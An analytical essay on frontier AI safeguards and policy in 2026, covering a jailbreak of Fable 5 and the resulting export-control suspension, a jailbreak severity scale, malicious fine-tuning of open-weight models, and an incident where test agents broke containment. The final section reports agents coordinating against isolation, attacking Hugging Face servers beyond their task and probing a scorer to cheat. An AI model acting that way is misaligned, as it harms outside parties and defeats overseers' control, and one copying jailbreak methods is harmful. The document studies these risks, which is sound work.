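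In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general use. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software so they could strengthen their systems before such capabilities spread. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version followed less than three months later.

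On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms that differed only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had yet used. Mythos 5 was for Glasswing partners and had its cyber safeguards lifted. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would therefore in effect have Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at cyber work than any other model.

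Fable 5 relies heavily on safety classifiers, alongside refusal training and later analysis of suspicious patterns of use. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. This fallback covers cybersecurity, most questions about biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback.

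Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. One external partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks altogether. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch, and began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days so that its staff could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

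### What the classifiers are meant to block

Most cyber skills are dual-use, so Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
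| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs and malware | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. The same high-risk dual-use request may come from a criminal or from a tester the target has hired, and the text often doesn't show which. A better classifier would not solve this, because the missing information is about the user.

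Most of the blocked requests in the low-risk category fall within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which to block. Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

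The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many make a request look only slightly safer than it is. That may be enough to get an answer to a harmless question inside the margin, but not to a request for a working attack. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, gets the model to do only one specific dangerous thing.

### The order of 12 June

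The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

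The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. It could comply only by blocking everyone, including Americans, from both models. Its other models stayed available.

Export controls suited this case poorly. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that governments designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas Fable 5's weights stayed in the United States while people abroad used the model over the internet. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order selectively, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost it. Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included people working on the safeguards, would also have lost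 access.

The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that a licence would no longer be needed to give access to Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its users were few and already known.

On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of the national security concerns. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that a single filter, trained against one technique, ended the 18-day standoff, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing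 centre, reviewed the safeguards first.

### What "over 99 per cent" measures

The technique came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells access to Claude through its cloud service. It bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

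The percentage covers only attempts that use the technique in Amazon's report, not all jailbreaks or all harmful requests. It is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the fault the government had complained about. An attacker who learns that the technique no longer works will try another, and the percentage does not measure how well Fable 5 would block that attempt. The evidence about unknown faults comes from the testing before launch and from CAISI's review. According to Anthropic, CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

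The percentage also doesn't cover the repair's effect on other users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

False alarms matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. In an invented example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The classifier blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only about 1 per cent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

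In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier blocks and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake, then

share of blocked requests that are harmful = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Better detection hardly changes the result. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, they would make up only about 1 per cent of what it blocked. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the classifier wrongly blocked only one harmless request in 10,000, about half of the blocked requests would be harmful.

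Suppose the developer widens the safety margin, which raises detection from 99 to 99.9 per cent and false alarms from 1 to 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, in ten million requests the classifier would stop nine more harmful ones and block about 400,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 44,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That might be worth it if the nine could cause a blackout, but not if they could only deface a website. Fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, since a user whose request the classifier wrongly blocks still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

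A single block is therefore a bad reason to ban a user. With the original invented figures, a user whose only request is blocked has a 1 per cent chance of being an attacker. The chance would rise to about half after two blocks in two requests and to 99 per cent after three in three, if each user sent only one kind of request and the classifier's mistakes were independent. In practice, the mistakes usually aren't independent. A security engineer's ordinary work looks like an attack every day, so the same innocent person may set off the classifier repeatedly. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep traffic for 30 days and look at the context, although this reduces privacy for everyone else.

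These reports do not give Anthropic's actual false alarm rate. The launch figure of under 5 per cent of sessions counts correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, includes blocks for biology and distillation, and predates the new classifier.

### Was the suspension justified?

The government acted on a warning that reached officials through Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. According to Reddie, officials feared that the jailbreak would let people use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. The fear was reasonable at first, given what Anthropic had written about Mythos 5. Officials had just learned of the jailbreak and could not yet know how much it would let people do.

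Anthropic responded with an argument about marginal risk. The company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing that other available models could not already provide.

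However, the comparison covers only the flaws in that report. A flaw that even Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy a test to show whether the technique would also have unlocked Fable 5's rarer skills. That would require trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but its post gives no results from such a test.

Anthropic also describes what the technique got Fable 5 to do as routine defensive work. That description fits searching for flaws that other models can find, which Anthropic classes as low-risk. It fits the code demonstrating an exploit less well, because Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 is supposed to block. Such a demonstration can be harmless when any model can produce it, but the classifiers still missed something they were meant to catch.

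The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the finding was, but the government has not published its own analysis and may have had reasons that outsiders can't assess. It would have been easy to defend a suspension of a few days while experts checked how far the technique reached. Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the concern. If so, it is harder to defend, because the company could not tell what evidence would be enough to get the order lifted.

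Anthropic also objected that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. That seems right if the rule ignores what a jailbreak lets attackers do. A rule could instead require a recall only when a jailbreak gives attackers a serious new capability, but someone would have to judge whether it does.

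Nobody involved was well placed to do this, because each had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic was losing business every day, Amazon had found the problem and had a commercial interest in the model's return, and CAISI belonged to the department that had issued the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process that is set by statute, has transparent rules and is based on technical facts.

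### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging such findings, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale considers four things, which Anthropic calls axes:

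- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill with AI models a person needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
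- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, scores zero.

Adding up the scores gives an initial level, which evaluators can raise but never lower. They might raise it if the technique has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This corrects a weakness of adding scores, which can understate the danger of a technique that works only once but may still produce a catastrophic result.

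Scoring starts with capability gain. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational, however easy the technique is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal, so the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the capability gain and the level are both zero, because every scanner already detects it.

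This sensibly avoids alarm over jailbreaks that only give attackers help they could already get elsewhere, but it shares the weakness of any judgement based on marginal risk. Whenever a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model are rated less severe on the scale, even though attackers now have more help.

A jailbreak's severity can also rise without any change to the model. A technique that one researcher has kept confidential scores zero for discoverability, but gets the maximum score once someone posts it online. Anyone using the scale would therefore need to score the same jailbreak more than once.

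By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would probably rank as informational, since other models could produce the same results. Anthropic helped write the scale after a dispute in which it had made this same argument, so a government may reasonably want to check the scores for itself. The draft gives the two sides common terms but doesn't appoint anyone to settle disagreements about what other tools can do, which was the main issue in June.

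### The voluntary process created ten days earlier

The government was already planning a more orderly procedure. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It required several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would use a threshold based on these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

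The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The developer and the government then choose those partners together, for example operators of critical infrastructure. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts had set 90 days.

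By its own text, this part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models, but the order leaves intact the powers that agencies hold under other laws, including export control. Ten days later, giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

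Meanwhile, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. But other developers now have a strong reason to make similar commitments, because they know the government can shut a model down at short notice.

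### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, though, that his company had submitted Astra, and he called the process productive.

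The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could otherwise train their models on them, and the questions might reveal flaws that the government knows about. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the main use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which it would want to keep private. But these reasons don't apply to the review procedure. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what evidence a developer can submit and how to appeal, while keeping every test question classified.

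Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can prepare months before a release, while a newcomer has to guess what they require. But Semafor relays a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the most advanced American models, so many smaller developers may never need one.

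OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, and Altman objected to the government "picking the customers". Early customers are valuable to a developer, and a month's delay can lose it a lead over its rivals. A government that helps choose those customers could favour its political allies or companies that sell to it, but it may also know better than a developer which power grids and banks are most exposed. Developers already choose early users, as OpenAI does in its Daybreak programme, and they have commercial reasons to prefer large clients. Published criteria would make favouritism by governments or developers easier to detect, but if the framework has any criteria, they are secret.

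### What a selective order would require

Anthropic shut out its American customers because it couldn't identify them. To enforce an order that applies only to some people, a developer must link each request to a person whose status has already been verified. This is much harder than asking for a passport at sign-up.

Suppose a Canadian engineer at an American bank asks the bank's internal assistant a question. The assistant sends the question through a cloud company to Fable 5, using the bank's access key. Anthropic can see the key but can't see who the engineer is. The engineer's IP address wouldn't show their nationality, because it only indicates where the computer is.

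For the order to work here, the bank would have to check the engineer's nationality and attach proof of eligibility to the request. The proof could be a digitally signed yes or no, so Anthropic wouldn't have to collect passport details. The cloud company would have to pass the proof on, and Anthropic's servers would have to verify it before answering. They could send ineligible requests to Opus 4.8, much as they already do when a classifier flags a request. Auditors would also need records showing that all three companies had followed the order.

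The government would have to decide in advance how to treat dual nationals and permanent residents, among other things. It is harder to decide whose nationality counts when an American starts a software agent that works overnight and a foreign colleague reads the results. The National Law Review article warns that companies may have to control who can reach a restricted model through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes data to it.

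Identity checks are more familiar among companies that rent out computing power for training, where customers are few and large. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a service answering requests handles huge numbers of small ones, many of them written by software, and that checking each request intrudes much further on privacy. Checking users would also take a long time. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. At a million checks a day, checking 200 million users would take more than six months, so a developer would need to finish before any order arrived.

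Even then, the checks would work best against people who weren't trying to evade them. Ansari finds that tools for governing deployed AI models work only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. A foreign intelligence service could use a stolen identity or pay an American to open an account. An order based on nationality would therefore reliably exclude foreign students and hospitals, but not the attackers governments worry about most.

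Lutnick's letter of 26 June took the more practical approach of approving organizations. Each listed organization already had a contract and knew its own staff, and the letter covered their foreign employees, so nobody had to check nationality. This works for Glasswing's limited group of partners but would be slow for a mass-market product. It also depends on every request passing through servers the developer controls, which is not the case once people have downloaded a model's weights.

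## Releasing weights that cannot be recalled: gpt-oss and later open models

People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's classifiers or account bans. If the developer later publishes a repaired version, the old copies still work, and an attacker who wants to exploit the fault will keep one.

Since further training can also remove the model's refusals, the developer must rely mostly on an inability argument, which is that the model could not do unacceptable harm even after a skilled attacker had altered it. This has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

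### OpenAI plays the attacker

OpenAI had to make this argument in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that this describes only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.)

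The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for the desired behaviour. One round rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general abilities intact. The researchers then trained the model to solve biology problems using a web browser, and separately trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They kept the altered models private.

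The biology version of gpt-oss improved greatly, mostly because it no longer refused and could search the web. The researchers compared it with a version of OpenAI's o3 that rarely refuses. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a weaker model should be below it too. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

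The altered gpt-oss was also compared with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest of the four, but its lead was clear on only one test, which used unpublished laboratory procedures. On average across four further tests that SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

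Training for cyberattacks achieved much less. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical when privately searching public code for flaws, but on a live network they would probably give the attacker away.

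OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how these results informed the decision to release the models. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that on most biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Outsiders who gave feedback on the research included SecureBio, METR and Daniel Kang, who studies how well AI agents exploit software flaws.

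### What the comparison assumes about marginal risk

OpenAI's second question, about marginal risk, assumes that an attacker who could not get gpt-oss would use DeepSeek or Kimi instead, with nearly the same result. The test scores support this, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treat scores as the only thing that matters. A model could also add risk by being easier to run or alter, or less prone to invent facts.

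The researchers gave gpt-oss malicious training and a browser but did not do the same for the three rivals, so the rivals' worst case was probably higher than their scores suggest. Equal treatment would likely have narrowed gpt-oss's lead, which favours OpenAI's conclusion.

The tests probably understate absolute risk. A patient attacker might do better than the researchers, who had a fairly small set of training problems, used simple tools and did not try to teach the model the dangerous texts that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. The gap below High was also small in biology, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High only weeks before.

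The more serious difficulty is that small steps add up. Suppose that each new open model beats the previous best by four points on a biology test, about the lead that SecureBio measured over DeepSeek. No single release looks like a significant advance, yet eight of them raise the score by 32 points, and a developer that asks only about marginal risk has no point at which it must stop. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss when it asked whether the model could reach the High threshold.

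### What developers can build into the weights

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering it from the training data. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject, which takes more data and effort than removing refusals from a model that has already learned it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others, argues that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

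Filtering is difficult because filters miss some dangerous documents and discard some harmless ones. Suppose Alder's training data contains 100 million documents, of which 10,000 explain how to attack a waterworks. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly discards 1 per cent of everything else leaves 500 dangerous documents and removes about a million harmless ones. The harmless documents it removes will cluster around related subjects, such as the engineers' own manuals, so Alder-3 may become worse at defending waterworks, even though losing 1 per cent of the data hardly matters in general.

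The gpt-oss study partly tests whether removing biology data from training works as a safeguard. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have been worse at biology than OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained without the halving. After both were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well on biology. This suggests that trimming the data achieves little, but it is only weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model can learn most of a subject from half the texts.

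Even perfect filtering of the training data removes only the knowledge a model would have memorised. Someone can still paste the missing document into a prompt or connect the model to a search engine, and a model with good reading comprehension may be able to use the information. The browser was one of the two main sources of improvement in gpt-oss's biology scores. Filtering may still hinder beginners, who often don't know which document they need, but it is a poor defence against experts who have access to the relevant literature.

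It also works better against some dangers than others. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, describes it as promising mainly for dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, and calls even this an active research question. Skill at cyberattacks depends less on particular texts. When gpt-oss failed at hacking puzzles, it usually mismanaged its time, misused its tools or gave up too early. Fixing those weaknesses to make a model a better programming assistant also makes it better at cyberattacks.

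Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. How much this helps depends on how much training it takes to restore those abilities, which may be little for a model that remains a good programmer.

### How long an access restriction lasts

Open models also limit what access controls on closed models can achieve. OpenAI can keep Astra's attack skills from the public only until someone publishes the weights of a model with similar skills. This delay is called the open-weight lag, and both AISI and the research group Epoch AI have measured it. Epoch has a general capability index and a separate one for cyber skills.

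| What was compared | Open model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, average since January 2026 | The best at each time | 4 months | Epoch AI, May |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI, July |
| Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | AISI, July |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI, July |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Over 7 months | AISI, July |
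| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October |

The general lag is 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI puts the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It trusts its results on short tasks more than those on networks, because it has many short tasks and only a few networks. It made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

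A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in capability. If the length of cyber task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, closed models that are 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This fits CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The lag also doesn't protect against what open models can already do. When the two governments' institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or carrying out attacks, The Decoder reports.

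Astra was released in September 2026. If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, an open model with similar attack skills will appear between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess. AISI warns that its measurements do not show whether open models will soon match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* suggests that they had not matched it by the summer, since GLM-5.3, released in August, scored the same as closed models from around January or February.

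Defenders get only part of this period. If the lag is six months and Alder takes two to vet the waterworks and other customers, they have four months to find and repair their flaws. A waterworks that updates its control software once a year would gain nothing unless it changed its schedule. Publishing a fix also creates a risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

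Running an open model can be very cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on one of its networks costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro is less capable at these attacks, but many cheap attempts may partly make up for this on an undefended network.

Restricting access is still worthwhile if defenders use the time before open models catch up to repair flaws. A developer should therefore judge a programme like Daybreak by how many flaws its members repair in that time. Afterwards, the restriction mostly inconveniences honest users, and the developer needs a new reason to keep it.

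### Should developers publish the weights?

Open models have large benefits that closed ones cannot easily match. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to the weights, and when a company runs a model on its own machines, nobody else can change or withdraw it. A hospital running an open model would have been unaffected when Fable 5 disappeared on 12 June. Open models also cut costs. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that the bank Revolut reduced its coding costs by 90 per cent after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models.

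Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest reason for open models, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information, and that restricting these models is a greater danger than the models themselves.

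The two sides disagree most sharply about defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, who thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

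Both are right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, while most hospitals have to wait for a supplier. A release that helps defenders like Hugging Face may leave those who have to wait worse off. The developer cannot recall the weights if that happens, but a developer that has waited too long can still publish them.

Some participants in the debate have commercial interests in its outcome. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic also loses customers to such models. Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips they run on. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but they are reasons to prefer independent measurements like AISI's.

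Most of the benefits don't depend on the most dangerous models. Revolut's savings and a good deal of safety research would still be possible under a rule that withheld only models above a high threshold for biological or cyberattack capability. Cato's objection is therefore much stronger against general limits on open models than against this narrow rule. The argument about power is harder to answer, because the rule would leave the most capable models under the control of a few companies. Giving outside researchers and defenders access to those models would help, but the companies would still decide who gets it.

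Waiting also produces evidence. By the time an open developer matches a closed model, the public has often used the closed model for months, and the closed model's developer has seen what people try to do with it. This record will understate the danger because classifiers and bans stopped some attempts, but it is more evidence than OpenAI had for Astra.

### What open developers published in 2026

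When Thinking Machines released its Inkling models in July 2026, it followed much the same approach as OpenAI. It ran its own tests, carried out a worst-case fine-tuning study and gave four outside organizations early access. Among them, FAR.AI tried to elicit dangerous weapons and cyberattack capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

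It did address one gap in the gpt-oss comparison by considering, besides test scores, whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. For more capable models, it proposes widening access in stages, for example through a monitored service, fine-tuning on its own servers and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

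DeepSeek published a more formal rule in December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company tests every model it is considering for open release, and runs these tests without the safeguards of its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers in each area.

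| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

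Testing a model without the service's safeguards is clearly better than testing it with them. But removing only those safeguards is a milder test than malicious fine-tuning, because the refusals trained into the weights remain.

The tiers also depend on rivals' releases. If another company publishes a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming less dangerous. This is the same problem of small steps that Wallace and colleagues describe. L3 refers to fixed red lines, but it applies only once DeepSeek has caught up with the best closed models. While DeepSeek remains several months behind, this strictest condition will rarely apply.

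Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of any model in L2 or L3. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal and product teams, among others, and it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. Like OpenAI, the company therefore grades the risk of its own models, and it cannot recall the weights if a grade turns out to be wrong.

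Even so, outsiders can hold DeepSeek to a published rule, which many Chinese releases have lacked. According to an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian report, nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models, or 3.6 per cent. The American government's voluntary reviews don't fill the gap because they have reportedly left out open models so far.

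## Harm before release: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

DeepSeek's tiers, like most of the rules described so far, control who gets a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

### What happened

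OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a difficult set of tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had fewer safeguards than released models because the company wanted to measure what they could do. Containment failed, and from 11 to 13 July, without any person telling them to, agents attacked Hugging Face, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

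*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both nonprofits. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, and some refused.

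The attack began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass by cheating. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

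Other developers had similar incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes Anthropic tests in which models reached real systems although Anthropic had told them they were in an offline simulation. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies in May. Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing contractor's mistake, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's tests, which OpenAI cited in July, had already shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks on simulated networks.

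### Why a check at release comes too late

A test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. To find out what a model can do, a developer turns off refusals, sets very hard tasks and allows many attempts. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. A release review limited to the public version would have missed most of the danger.

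Testers have a good reason to turn off refusals, which can lower a model's score on the intended task, but monitoring and isolation don't have that effect. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, and could have used them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well they would catch future incidents, because OpenAI improved their ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying this one.

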